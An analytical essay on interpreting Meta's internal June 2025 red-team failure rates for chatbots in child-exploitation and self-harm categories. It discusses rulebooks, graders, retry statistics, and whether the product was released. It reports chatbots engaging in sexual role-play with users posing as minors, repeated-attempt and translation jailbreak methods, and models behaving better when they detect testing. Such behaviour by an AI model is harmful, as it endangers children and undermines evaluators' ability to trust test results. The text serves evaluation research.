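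Until late August 2025, Meta's chatbots could discuss suicide, self-harm and disordered eating with teenagers when Meta deemed it "appropriate", according to TechBriefly (2025). Two careful testers could easily disagree about what was appropriate, so the 54.8% failure rate for suicide and self-harm might depend partly on how strict the testers were.

### The stricter rules of autumn 2025

At the end of August, The Decoder (2025) reported that Meta's chatbots would no longer talk to teenagers about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders or romance, and would instead direct them to professional support. In September, Business Insider obtained updated guidelines for the contractors who train the chatbots.

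Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots* lists the main prohibitions. The chatbots must not engage in romantic role-play if the user is a minor or asks the chatbot to play one. They also must not produce content that "enables, encourages, or endorses" child sexual abuse. This wording is close to Llama Guard's definition of the same hazard, so Meta's internal rules and its public safety tool may have a common source.

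Some of the distinctions are fine. According to TechBriefly, chatbots can "discuss" child sexual abuse for academic, educational or clinical purposes, where "discuss" means "providing information without visualization". A minor can ask for a love story in the style of *Romeo and Juliet* as long as neither the minor nor the chatbot is a character in it. But chatbots can't advise a minor about holding hands or hugging if the contact might be romantic. A chatbot that gave a 15-year-old sensible advice about holding hands on a date would therefore break the rules, although few parents would call that a safety failure.

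Fox News reported that contractors were using the guidelines to test the chatbot, but Engadget and TechBriefly mentioned only training. If contractors used them for testing too, the June testers may have had an earlier version. However, Meta had only recently updated the guidelines when Business Insider obtained them, so the new restrictions probably did not apply to the June tests. Stone told Business Insider that the guidelines reflected Meta's policy against sexualised or romantic role-play involving minors. He had described a similar policy in August without using the word "romantic".

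| Chatbot's behaviour | Probable rule in June 2025 | Rule by the end of September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Romantic talk with a child | Allowed by the Content Risk Standards | Forbidden, apart from stories about other people |
| Describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Discussing self-harm with a teenager | Allowed when "appropriate" | Forbidden; the chatbot should direct the teenager to professional support |
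| Demeaning people because of their race | Allowed by an exception to the ban on hate speech | No change reported |

### Ten conversations and two failure rates

A tester might pose as a 12-year-old in ten conversations with a chatbot. The chatbot could change the subject in four, flirt with the child without saying anything sexual in another four, and describe the child as sexually desirable in the remaining two.

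Under the Content Risk Standards as they stood in June 2025, only the last two conversations are failures, so the failure rate is 20%. Under the autumn guidelines, the four flirtatious conversations also fail, which raises the rate to 60% even though the chatbot's responses are the same.

If Meta repeated its June tests in October under the new rules, the failure rate could rise even if the chatbot had become somewhat safer. A low rate under permissive rules is also not very reassuring, because the company may later forbid some of the replies that passed.

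### Which rules did the testers use?

The public doesn't know which rulebook Meta's testers used, and no reply to Markey's question about it has turned up. Hawley's demands included Meta's "evaluator guidelines" and a list of every product the standards governed. Meta missed his deadline, which it blamed on a technical issue, but it had begun to hand over documents by the time Fox News wrote about the contractor guidelines, so Senate staff may already know which rulebook the testers used.

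Meta could plausibly have defined failure using the standards themselves, the policies that Stone said the standards contradicted, or the Llama Guard definitions. All three mainly cover sexual content, and none clearly forbids a chatbot from flirting with a teenager in a non-sexual way.

This suggests that most of the replies counted in the 66.8% contained something worse than flirting, such as sexual content about children or help with abusing them. If so, the figure is more alarming than it would be under the autumn guidelines, which also forbid a lot of milder behaviour.

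This is only an inference, though. The testers may have used a stricter rulebook that has never become public. A company considering new rules might well test a product against them first to see how much the product would have to change.

### How Meta defines a violation rate

For its 2023 paper on the language model Llama 2, Meta had human raters score replies on a five-point scale, on which 1 was a severe safety violation and 2 a minor or moderate one. Three people rated each reply, and the majority decided whether it was a violation. The "violation percentage" was the share of replies that scored 1 or 2, so it counted severe violations together with lesser ones.

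Meta's 2024 paper on Llama 3 used "violation rate" for how often a model's replies broke a safety policy, and "false refusal rate" for how often the model refused a harmless request. The second rate matters because a chatbot that refused every request would have no violations but would be useless. The public figures from the June 2025 report do not include a false refusal rate.

The definition has changed little since then. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, defines violations by the company's content safety policy. The policy lists forbidden kinds of content and describes when the model should refuse and what a safe reply looks like. It applies to research versions of the model and to the released product. If Meta did the same a year earlier, the testers would have held an unreleased product to the same rules as a released one.

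Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) uses the same definition, but the rates it reports for the same models are much lower than those from April. Both documents include StrongREJECT v2, a test that measures how often attackers can get a model to violate the policy. In April the rate was 44.6% for Muse Spark and 81.7% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In July the rates for the same two models were 25.2% and 51.0%.

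The models probably hadn't become that much safer in ten weeks. On FORTRESS, another test of harmful requests, Muse Spark went from 20.3 to 20.2 and Gemini stayed at 29.8. The most likely explanation is that Meta changed the attacks or the scoring in StrongREJECT v2. Comparing one model's April figure with the other's July figure could therefore be badly misleading.

### One reply or a whole conversation

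In the invented example, each conversation counted as one test, and six of the ten failed under the autumn guidelines, a failure rate of 60%. If each conversation contained five chatbot replies, and each failed conversation had one violating reply, a tester who counted replies would find six violations in 50 and report a failure rate of 12%.

Testers have more chances to make a chatbot fail in a long conversation. In Meta's April tests, Muse Spark performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 when attackers sent a single message. When an automated attacker could continue the conversation and adapt to the replies, it succeeded 44.6% of the time against Muse Spark and 37.6% against GPT-5.4. If the June 2025 testers used long conversations, the high failure rates are less surprising and may be more relevant to companion chatbots, which people tend to talk to for a long time.

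Testers can also try the same scenario several times, since a chatbot may respond differently each time. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft study the "attack success rate", which is the share of attacks judged to have produced the forbidden behaviour. For the product being attacked, this is the failure rate. They warn that the term has different meanings across studies and even within them, partly because researchers combine repeated attempts in different ways.

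How testers count failures can greatly change the rate they report. Suppose a chatbot gives a violating response in 20% of attempts, and testers try every scenario five times. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all five responses are safe is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Testers who fail the chatbot on any scenario with at least one violating response would therefore report a failure rate of about 67%, almost exactly Meta's figure for child sexual exploitation. Testers who count each attempt separately would report 20%.

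There is no evidence that Meta counted this way, but both methods are reasonable. A single reply that helps someone abuse a child is serious even if the chatbot refused four times first, while a rate per attempt is more useful for judging how consistently the chatbot follows its rules.

### People or software as graders

A person or a program also had to decide whether each reply broke the rules, and Meta could have used people. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) reported in August 2025 on contract workers who reviewed people's conversations with Meta's chatbots to improve the chatbots. *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Wired investigation that found hundreds of contractors on a Meta project had posed as teenagers to test how ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, a companion chatbot service,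 handled suicide, drugs and sex. So Meta had access to human reviewers and to people who could play a teenager, but neither article connects them to the June 2025 tests.

It could also have used a classifier such as Llama Guard, which can grade thousands of replies far more cheaply than people can and spares them from reading disturbing material. But a classifier's mistakes can distort the reported failure rate. Suppose it catches 95% of violating replies but also wrongly flags 30% of acceptable ones. If the chatbot's true failure rate were 57%, the classifier would correctly flag about 54% of all replies and wrongly flag another 13%, so the reported rate would be about 67%. A classifier that missed many violations would make the reported rate lower than the true one.

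Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish between the criteria for a violation and the "judge", meaning the person or program that applies them. When a company's policy sets the criteria, the ideal is an expert's decision about whether a reply broke the policy, and the judge is often a very imperfect substitute for that expert. Criteria can also be precise but useless. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a rule that counts any reply containing the word "hibiscus" as unsafe. Any judge could apply this rule perfectly, but the result would have nothing to do with safety.

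Meta's rules are difficult to apply because many of them depend on context. A grader has to decide whether a reply about abuse is educational or encourages it, and whether a love story is about the user or somebody else. Software that only looks for forbidden words would probably fail a chatbot for explaining to a child how to report abuse.

Refusals can be hard to grade too, particularly in the "suicide and self harm" category. If a teenager mentions self-harm and the chatbot replies only that it can't discuss the subject, the reply would pass under Llama Guard's definition because it doesn't encourage self-harm. It could still fail under the rules Meta announced in late August 2025, because the chatbot should also have directed the teenager to professional help.

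### Filters and the user's age

The failure rate also depends on which version of the model Meta tested. Meta's July 2026 report distinguishes the model on its own from the "System", which is the model with the safeguards Meta adds at release. It also describes a "Helpful" version, which Meta has not trained to refuse requests and uses to find out what the model can do.

Meta says it tested Muse Spark before and after applying protections, and that these tests covered its long-standing child safety policies. If the testers did the same in June 2025, they would have had two failure rates for each category, and the 66.8% could be either one.

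Failure rates with and without safeguards may differ by a little or a lot. When Meta tested requests for help with cyberattacks in April 2026, attackers succeeded 9.0% of the time against Muse Spark alone and 8.2% against Meta AI with its safeguards. But Muse Spark already refused most of those requests, so there was little left for the safeguards to block. There is much more for them to block when a product fails two thirds of its tests. For example, if a filter had blocked half of the violating responses, the failure rate for users would have been 33.4% instead of 66.8%.

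The user's age affects the scoring too, because Meta's rules on romance and self-harm differ for minors. Hawley asked Meta for documents on what it does when it doesn't know a user's age. Graders would have needed the same guidance, because they had to decide whether to treat a user of unclear age as a child before they could score the conversation.

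## Which product was tested, and had it been released?

Nobody has publicly named the product tested in the June 2025 report, and Meta and McCoy disagreed about whether it was ever released. If children could use it, Meta had measured a danger they faced, rather than a problem it caught before anyone outside the company had access.

### What Meta and McCoy said

Meta spokesman Andy Stone responded on X to the Axios story. "After our red teaming efforts revealed concerns, we did not launch this product," he wrote, calling this "the very reason we test products in the first place".

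This is more specific than a general denial, since Stone said that Meta tested the product, found problems and then decided against a launch. But he didn't name the product, say when Meta made the decision, or say whether a small group of users had tried it first. Technology companies often test a feature on a fraction of their users before announcing it, and they may not call that a launch.

McCoy told the court that the document showed "outcomes of the product when it was deployed". He added that, given how severe some of the conversations were, this was "not something that I would want an under-18 user to be exposed to". According to Axios, the second remark referred to AI Studio, a detail missing from the first version of its story. The remark doesn't establish that any under-18 user had been exposed.

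Hughes reported McCoy's wider claim that Meta released chatbot features without proper testing. McCoy based that claim on several documents, so he may not have been referring to the June 2025 report.

Stone could ask his colleagues what Meta had launched, while McCoy had to work it out from documents. But McCoy was under oath and had access to the report, and Stone was defending his employer on social media during a trial.

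### What "deployed" could mean

A deployed product is usually one that people are using, but software engineers also talk about deploying a program to a test server that only colleagues can reach. McCoy is a computer scientist and could have meant that.

He could also have been distinguishing the complete product, including its filters, from the language model alone. In that case, the product failed 66.8% of the child exploitation tests with Meta's safeguards on, which would be more worrying than the same rate without them.

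The public quotation is only a fragment, and the lawyer's question would probably make its meaning clear. If the lawyer asked whether Meta ran the tests before or after release, McCoy meant that they took place after release. If the lawyer asked whether Meta had tested the whole product or just the model, McCoy's answer doesn't show that the product had been released.

Still, McCoy probably used "deployed" to mean that people were using the product, though he may have been wrong about that. He was speaking to a jury, and an expert witness would know that most jurors would take "deployed" to mean "released". He also argued on the same day that Meta had released chatbots without testing them properly.

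### When teenagers could use AI Studio

AI Studio began rolling out in the US on 29 July 2024, just over ten months before the date on the internal report. Meta said in *Create Your Own Custom AI With AI Studio* (2024) that using AI Studio required no technical skills. Creators could also use it to make an AI version of themselves that answered their followers' common questions.

The dates when teenagers could use the product are harder to establish. 404 Media's *Instagram Is Blocking Minors from Accessing Chatbot Platform AI Studio* reports that several test accounts with under-18 birthdates got an error message instead of the page for creating and discovering chatbots. Instagram introduced this block after The Wall Street Journal's investigations of Meta's chatbots. The Journal had reported on sexual role-play in April 2025, so the block may already have existed on 6 June.

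But either the block left some characters within teenagers' reach or it didn't last:

- After the criticism of its rulebook in August 2025, Meta promised to stop minors from using custom chatbots that other users had designed for sexual role-play, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. It would hardly have needed to promise this if minors were already cut off from all such chatbots.
- On 8 September, Markey was still urging Meta to keep minors off its chatbots, a request he had first made in 2023.
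- In October, Ortutay (2025), in *With half of teens regularly turning to AI companions*, reported that the promised switch for parents would not arrive until early 2026.

One possible explanation is that Instagram hid the AI Studio page from teenagers while leaving some characters available elsewhere in Meta's apps.

Meta announced a complete pause on teenagers' access to its AI characters on 23 January 2026, while it built a new version. The pause would apply worldwide and start "in the coming weeks", according to an update to the post by Mosseri and Wang, so some teenagers may still have been talking to the characters in February, shortly before McCoy testified. It covered people who had given a teenager's birthday and people who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age-prediction technology flagged as suspected teenagers. Under-18s were still limited to the general assistant in mid-2026,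 according to Meta's help page *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask*.

About seven and a half months passed between the date on the June 2025 report and the announcement of the pause. Teenagers could probably access at least some AI characters for much of that time.

### If Meta tested AI Studio itself

If the tests were of the public version of AI Studio, McCoy's "deployed" has its ordinary meaning. It would also make sense that Axios connected his remark about under-18s to AI Studio, and that NYU Tandon said the tests were of Meta's "AI chatbots" without calling any of them unreleased.

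The timing is also plausible. The Journal's reporting in April would have given Meta a good reason to red-team AI Studio in May. Tests in 2025 would fit McCoy's complaint about improper testing, because they came too late to inform the decision to launch in July 2024.

Stone's denial is hard to reconcile with the tested product being AI Studio, which Meta had announced on its website and people could use in the Instagram app. If he was wrong, he denied the launch of a well-known product while New Mexico's lawyers held a document that could contradict him. He may have been misinformed, but no correction from Meta has turned up. Axios had watched the results being presented in court and still accepted his account enough to put "unreleased" in its headline.

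If this explanation is right, minors were very probably exposed to the product that failed the tests, and Meta would have known about the failures for months while some teenagers could still use the product. Meta tightened its rules on romance and self-harm in that period, so the version teenagers were using by October may have been safer than the one tested.

### If Meta tested a separate product and abandoned it

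The simplest reading of Stone's post is that Meta built a new chatbot, tested it, disliked the results and dropped it. The references to "its product" in the original Axios story fit this reading, as do the high failure rates, since a prototype may not have all its safeguards yet. It is also plausible that Meta would abandon a chatbot, because its own safety staff had opposed some of its plans for romantic characters in early 2024.

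But if Meta withheld the chatbot because of bad test results, it is less clear why New Mexico's lawyers wanted the jury to see the report. Their expert was arguing that Meta released products without proper testing, and this chatbot would be a counterexample. Fortune (2026) reported that in her closing argument Linda Singer, a lawyer for the state, blamed the safety problems on a corporate philosophy that "chose growth and engagement over children's safety". Meta's lawyers could have cited the June 2025 report in response.

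New Mexico may have wanted the report only as evidence of what Meta knew about its chatbots in general. The state's lawyers may also have misunderstood the report, particularly if they couldn't tell from it whether Meta had launched the product.

Alternatively, McCoy may have shown the jury several documents about chatbots. His comment about deployment, or the one about under-18s, could then have referred to a document other than the one with the failure rates. A reporter watching fast-moving testimony on video could easily have treated the documents as one.

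If Meta tested a separate product and abandoned it before release, no minor outside the company's tests would have used it. The failure rates would then be weak evidence about the AI characters that teenagers were using, unless those characters relied on the same model or safeguards.

### If Meta tested a new version of an existing product

Suppose the cinema chain from the earlier example built a voice version of its film chatbot, found in tests that it gave away endings, and scrapped it. A spokesman could truthfully say that the company never launched the product, while a witness could just as truthfully say that the tests were of the cinema's chatbot, which customers were using every day.

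Something similar may have happened at Meta, because AI Studio has changed while keeping the same name. It launched on the language model Llama 3.1, and by April 2025 Meta had a newer model, Llama 4. In August 2026 Meta announced that it was upgrading existing characters to its "latest model infrastructure". A red team that tested such an upgrade before launch would be testing a version of AI Studio that Meta had not yet released.

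The characters for teenagers that Meta was developing in January 2026 were another unreleased version. They are supposed to give age-appropriate responses and stick to topics such as education, sport and hobbies (Diallo, 2026, *Meta Pauses Teen Access to AI Characters*). There is no evidence that this version existed in June 2025, or that the tests covered any particular upgrade.

If Meta did test a new version, Stone could be right that it never launched, and Axios could be right that McCoy was talking about AI Studio. That would also help explain the state's interest in the report, since a closely related version would have been on the market.

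McCoy's use of "deployed" is still a problem. He may have meant deployed to a test server, or known that AI Studio was on the market and not realized that the testers were using a different version. "Product" is also a slightly odd word for a new model or feature, although companies use it loosely.

Minors would not have used the tested version in this case, but some could have been using the older one. The older version's failure rate could have been lower if the new feature made the chatbot unsafe, or higher if the new version had better safeguards but still wasn't good enough to release. Red teams sometimes test the current version alongside a new one to see whether a change has made things worse. If Meta's team did so, the June 2025 report contains failure rates for a chatbot that people were using.

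Of the three explanations, an unreleased version fits the public statements best, because neither Stone nor Axios has to be wrong. That fit is only modest evidence, since the explanation is vague enough to fit almost anything the two sides might have said. An abandoned separate product is also plausible. The released AI Studio is the least likely, because Stone's denial would have to be false.

### Where the answer might be

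Stone did not name the product in his post, and New Mexico's First Judicial District Court did not mention AI Studio in its judgment. The court did remark that Meta was surprised by how teenagers used the chatbots. Those must have been chatbots people could use, so the court evidently heard about more than an unreleased product, but the judge didn't say which chatbots he meant.

No mention of the tests has turned up in coverage of the closing arguments on 23 March either. By then, the state's claim for money did not depend on whether Meta had launched the chatbot. Bloomberg Government reported that Singer based the claim on an estimated 208,700 teenage users of Instagram and Facebook, with a penalty of $5,000 per user under each of two consumer protection laws.

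The trial recording by Courtroom View Network could be more helpful, because it should include the question that led McCoy to say "deployed" and his answer if Meta's lawyers asked whether the product had launched. However, it might clarify what he meant and still not show whether he was right.

Both sides submitted proposed findings of fact after the trial, on 12 June 2026, and the court noted that they relied on evidence from both phases of the case. If the state's filing cited the June 2025 report, it probably gave an exhibit number and may have named the product. Meta's filing could contain its response to the report.

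The June 2025 report would be the best evidence of what the red team tested, since testers normally record the product and version. It might not show whether the product was later released, because Stone said that Meta made its decision after the tests. Meta's internal record of the decision not to launch would be the most useful document for that. It should give the date and the product's name, and it might show whether anyone outside the company had already used the product. No public copy of this record has turned up.

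## What can a 66.8% failure rate show?

When the failure rates became public, Meta said that red teamers set out to provoke bad answers, so their results are a poor guide to what people usually experience. It had objected similarly in April 2025, after The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) described hundreds of test conversations with Meta's chatbots, some with testers who claimed to be minors. A Meta spokesman called that use of the product "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical".

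The objection is right about how often failures happen in ordinary use, but it is a weaker reason to dismiss the results, because some users also try to provoke bad answers.

### Failures divided by tests

The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of tests, so it depends on which tests the testers choose. If the red team in the cinema example had added 950 questions about ticket prices to its 50 attempts, the rate would have fallen from 60% to 3%, even though the chatbot would have been just as easy to trick.

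Developers commonly test a new model on conversations in which their existing models gave poor answers, which makes a high failure rate likely. OpenAI does this, and warns in its safety documentation for GPT-5.5 that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". If Meta built its tests from past failures, 66.8% might even have been an improvement, since the product would have handled a third of those cases properly.

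Estimating how often real users would see a failure takes a second number:

failures in real use ≈ share of conversations that resemble the tests × failure rate in those conversations

Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 10,000 real conversations resembled Meta's tests and that those conversations failed at the same 66.8% rate. A million conversations would include 100 like the tests, and about 67 of them would fail. If 1 in 100 resembled the tests, about 6,700 in a million would fail. The public can't tell which figure is closer, and if the product never launched, there were no real conversations to count.

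The formula also leaves out failures in ordinary conversations. If the other 9,999 conversations in each 10,000 failed at a rate of one in 10,000, they would add another 100 failures per million conversations, more than the conversations resembling the tests would produce.

### Test rates and real use at OpenAI

OpenAI has published both kinds of figure for ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an earlier version of GPT-5 met the company's standards in only 27% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about mental health. That 73% failure rate is slightly worse than Meta's 66.8%, and the model was already in public use. Yet only about 0.01% of real messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, the same 1 in 10,000 as in the invented example. Those messages came from about 0.07% of the people who used ChatGPT in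 a given week.

A later OpenAI study compared the two kinds of rate directly. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, graded about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations and set the results beside those from OpenAI's difficult tests. One of their categories was forbidden sexual content involving minors. (The last column is the author's arithmetic.)

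| Model | Failure rate in difficult tests | Violating replies per 100,000 in real use | Test rate divided by real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.9% | 2.4 | About 380 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.7% | 9.4 | About 930 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.9% | 7.2 | About 130 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.4% | 12.3 | About 280 |

The last column varies far too much for people to convert a test rate into a real-world one. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had the same test rate, but GPT-5.2 produced three times as many violating replies in real use.

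In this category, the tests correctly predicted whether each new model would do better or worse than the last, although they greatly overstated the improvement in GPT-5.2. They were less reliable across all nine categories of forbidden content, predicting the direction of change in only seven of the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

Williams and colleagues had more success with a different method. They took real conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Grading those replies gave the right direction in 12 of the 13 cases. But this method needs conversations from a similar product, and it can miss rare but serious failures. One that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a sample of a million.

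### Meta's own estimate of real use

Meta has given one figure for real use. In response to the Journal's investigation, it estimated that sexual content made up 0.02% of the responses under-18s received from Meta AI and AI Studio over 30 days (Ha, 2025, *Meta’s celebrity-voiced chatbots allegedly engaged in sexually explicit conversations with minors*).

That is 1 response in 5,000, but a teenager who chats regularly gets many responses. If the average were 200 a month (another invented number), there would be one sexual response each month for every 25 teenagers. About 4% of teenagers might see one each, or far fewer might see many more each if the responses came in long sexual conversations.

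Something so rare is also hard to measure. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 innocent response in 1,000 would report a rate of at least 0.1%, five times Meta's estimate, even if the chatbots had produced no sexual content. Meta must have used a more precise method. More precise systems usually miss more of the real cases, as OpenAI describes. Meta's 0.02% could therefore be too low, though the available accounts don't explain how the company arrived at it.

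The 0.02% is a share of everything the chatbots wrote to teenagers, including homework help, while the 66.8% is a share of the tests in one category, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

### Why real attempts might fail more or less often

The invented example assumed that the chatbot fails as often against real attempts as it does in tests. It could easily fail less often, because red teamers know many ways to get round a chatbot's rules, while a curious teenager may give up at the first refusal. A finished product may also have filters that the tested version lacked.

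But there are reasons to expect the opposite. A real user can spend weeks with one character and can choose one designed for sexual role-play. The Journal reviewed user-made companions that Meta recommended as "popular" and found that the vast majority would take part in sexual scenarios with adults. Some tried to steer the conversation toward sex themselves, so the user needed no skill to elicit it.

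Some of Meta's own tests also required little manipulation. In an internal note quoted by the Journal, an employee described several red-teaming examples where the chatbot broke its rules "within a few prompts", even when the tester claimed to be 13. The note predates the June 2025 report, and Meta tightened some safeguards after the Journal's investigation, so the note may not describe the product that had the 66.8% failure rate.

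People who worked on the chatbots also told the Journal that "companionship" was the main use of AI personas. Companionship can be innocent, but romantic conversations are probably more common on a companion chatbot than on a general assistant.

Models may also behave better when they can tell they are being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to sort conversations, it classified at least 98.9% of those from standard tests as tests, but only 5.4% of the real ones. This is weak evidence about Meta's figures, because the standard tests covered subjects such as coding, mathematics and deception, not child safety, and recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour.

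Whether the 66.8% rate is too high or too low probably depends on the user. A child who drifts into a sexual conversation may get fewer violating replies than Meta's testers did. A determined adult could get more, mainly because he can keep trying.

### What a persistent user could obtain

If testers opened a door lock in two out of three attempts, few people would buy it, even if the manufacturer truthfully replied that most visitors don't try to break in.

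Chouldechova and colleagues note that red teaming often serves as an "existence proof", meaning evidence that a system can produce some undesirable behaviour. The testers chose unusual scenarios, but if they correctly identified even one reply that would help somebody abuse a child, the product was capable of producing it. The 66.8% failure rate also suggests that failures did not take hundreds of attempts to find, unless Meta counted a test as failed after any one of many tries.

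A user who fails once can try again. If every try has the same chance *p* of producing a violating response, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one violating response in *k* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.668, this gives an 89.0% chance of at least one success in two tries and 99.6% in five. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that even an attack with a 1% chance per try has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 tries.

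They also tested this on Llama 2-7B, a small, older Meta model. They first asked it 50 harmful questions once each, without disguising them. One automated evaluator, a language model following written scoring instructions, counted none of the answers as harmful. When they asked each question 100 times, the same evaluator found at least one harmful answer for half of the questions. If all the questions had been equally risky, a 0.7% chance of a harmful answer per try would have produced that result.

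The main problem with the formula is that the scenarios probably weren't equally risky. If Meta's product always failed in 66.8% of them and never in the rest, trying again would make no difference.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by giving each request its own chance of success. It assumes these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, and estimates the curve's shape from a limited number of tries. With 100 tries per request, its predictions of the success rate after 1,000 tries were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

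The table compares three possibilities, each with a 66.8% failure rate on the first try. The author calculated the figures, and the middle column uses one invented beta distribution (with parameters 0.668 and 0.332), under which most scenarios are either very easy or very hard.

| Tries | All scenarios equally risky | Risk varies between scenarios | Scenarios always fail or never fail |
|---|---|---|---|
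| 1 | 66.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| 2 | 89.0% | 77.9% | 66.8% |
| 3 | 96.3% | 82.8% | 66.8% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 87.6% | 66.8% |

Real tries may also depend on one another. Users learn from refusals, which improves their chances, but a company can suspend an account after several suspicious requests. If the 66.8% already allowed for several tries per scenario, putting it into the formula would count the retries twice.

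### How many tests did Meta run?

The number of tests isn't public, but the percentages contain a small clue. The calculations here are the author's arithmetic, not Meta's.

If the rates are plain proportions rounded to one decimal place, a rate of 66.8% requires at least 184 tests, with 123 failures. A rate of 63.6% requires at least 11 tests, with 7 failures, and 54.8% requires at least 31, with 17 failures. Meta may have run far more tests than this, or could have run fewer if it weighted them or averaged several rates.

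A 95% confidence interval shows how much chance could have affected a failure rate. If Meta repeatedly drew new sets of tests from the same pool and calculated an interval for each set, about 95% of the intervals would contain the failure rate for the whole pool.

| Category and failure rate | Interval at the minimum number of tests | Interval at 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation, 66.8% | 60% to 73% (184 tests) | 64% to 70% |
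| Sex-related crimes, violent crimes and hate, 63.6% | 35% to 85% (11 tests) | 61% to 67% |
| Suicide and self-harm, 54.8% | 38% to 71% (31 tests) | 52% to 58% |

These are Wilson intervals. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) simulated pass-or-fail results and found the Wilson method to be one of the two best for small samples.

If the tests were independent, even the minimum of 1,000 gives a reasonably precise failure rate for child sexual exploitation, but not one precise to a decimal place. With that many tests, "about two thirds" describes the evidence better than 66.8%.

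The product did 3.2 percentage points worse on child sexual exploitation than on the second category. With 1,000 tests in each category, the 95% interval for that gap runs from about −1 to 7 points, so the difference could be chance. Meta would have needed roughly 1,700 tests in each to rule out chance by the usual standard. For the 12-point gap between child sexual exploitation and suicide, about 130 tests in each would have been enough.

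However, Bowyer and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that questions in AI tests tend to be related and models' answers to them correlated, which makes standard intervals too narrow. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, the usual justification for those intervals.) Suppose Meta's testers wrote 20 versions of each of 50 scenarios. If the versions of each scenario nearly always passed or failed together, the 1,000 tests would contain little more information than 50, and the interval around 66.8% would be about 53% to 78%.

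Running more tests can't fix a biased choice of scenarios. A million tests would give a very precise failure rate for the kind of scenario Meta chose, but they still wouldn't show how often real users encounter such failures.

### Can attack success rates be compared?

The attack success rate, which is the failure rate of the product under attack, is often used to rank chatbots and methods of attacking them. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many of these rankings are unsound. They liken such rankings to a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, which is meaningless even if both numbers are accurate.

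They say a comparison is fair only if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and the tests measure those quantities accurately. They give examples of studies that fail to meet each condition.

One study reported an 89% success rate for its own attack and 31% for a rival. Its own attack got 392 chances per request and the rival got one. Chouldechova and colleagues then tried a method with no ingenuity whatever, which was to ask Llama 2 the same harmful questions 50 times. It succeeded on 83% of them, not far behind the 88% that another study had reported for the best of 17 sophisticated attacks. (The two studies used different judges, so even this comparison is rough.)

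Poorly chosen test questions can also inflate a failure rate. A study of violations of AI companies' usage policies included ten questions on political activities and reported attack success rates above 80% for that category on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten questions and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of them. Seven were borderline and two were fine. A "child sexual exploitation" category could have the same problem if, for example, it included questions from worried parents.

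The judge's errors can also make one system look better than another. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two chatbots each fail half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each one's replies correctly. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on the two chatbots, so their measured failure rates average 60% for one and 46% for the other.

Nguyen and colleagues found far larger discrepancies in practice. They ran eight attacks on three language models and scored the results with three automated evaluators. Attacks that translated the request into a less widely spoken language succeeded 96.0% of the time according to one evaluator, 62.7% according to another and 2.7% according to the third. The first evaluator only checked for phrases typical of a refusal. The researchers read the 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 translated the request back into English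 without answering it. The evaluator counted these as successes because they contained no refusal.

The number of tries can also change which attack ranks higher. In one of Feng and colleagues' experiments on GPT-4.1-mini, the attack that was weaker on a single try had overtaken the other by the fifteenth.

If a company runs the same tests on two versions of a chatbot, with the same number of tries and a judge that is equally accurate on both, a large difference in failure rates probably reflects a real difference between the versions. A comparison between Meta's 66.8% and a rate from another company's tests doesn't meet those conditions. Meta's own three rates may not meet them either. The product did better on suicide and self-harm than on child sexual exploitation, but the tests on suicide and self-harm may have been easier.

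### What an interpretable report would state

There is no settled standard for reporting red-team results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent practices for AI testing as "only beginning to emerge". A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, leaves out red teaming. The international standards bodies ISO/IEC have a project on AI red teaming that would cover how to document and report findings. The project's listing dates its current stage to April 2025, less than two months before Meta's report.

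Chouldechova and colleagues want a precise definition of what the tests measure, questions whose answers would actually break the rules, and the judge's error rate on each system tested. Nguyen and colleagues say evaluators should report how failures accumulate when users repeat a request. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems with AI safety testing, recommends that evaluators report failure rates per try as well as per scenario, include uncertainty intervals, check for near-duplicate tests, and state the rule for stopping when an attack succeeds early.

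Applied to Meta's first category, this might produce a paragraph like the following, in which every detail except the 66.8% is invented:

> Our testers wrote 500 scenarios in which a user claims to be under 18 and seeks sexual conversation. They ran each one three times on the release version, with filters on. The product broke the attached policy at least once in 334 scenarios (66.8%, 95% interval 63% to 71%) and in 600 of 1,500 runs (40%). Two reviewers checked 200 results by hand and disagreed with the automated judge on 11. We chose scenarios we expected to be difficult, so these rates do not estimate how often users would see such replies.

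A reader could compare that 66.8% with the result of the same tests a month later and see that a single try failed much less often than the 66.8% suggests. Meta's testers must have had at least the basic counts to calculate the percentages.
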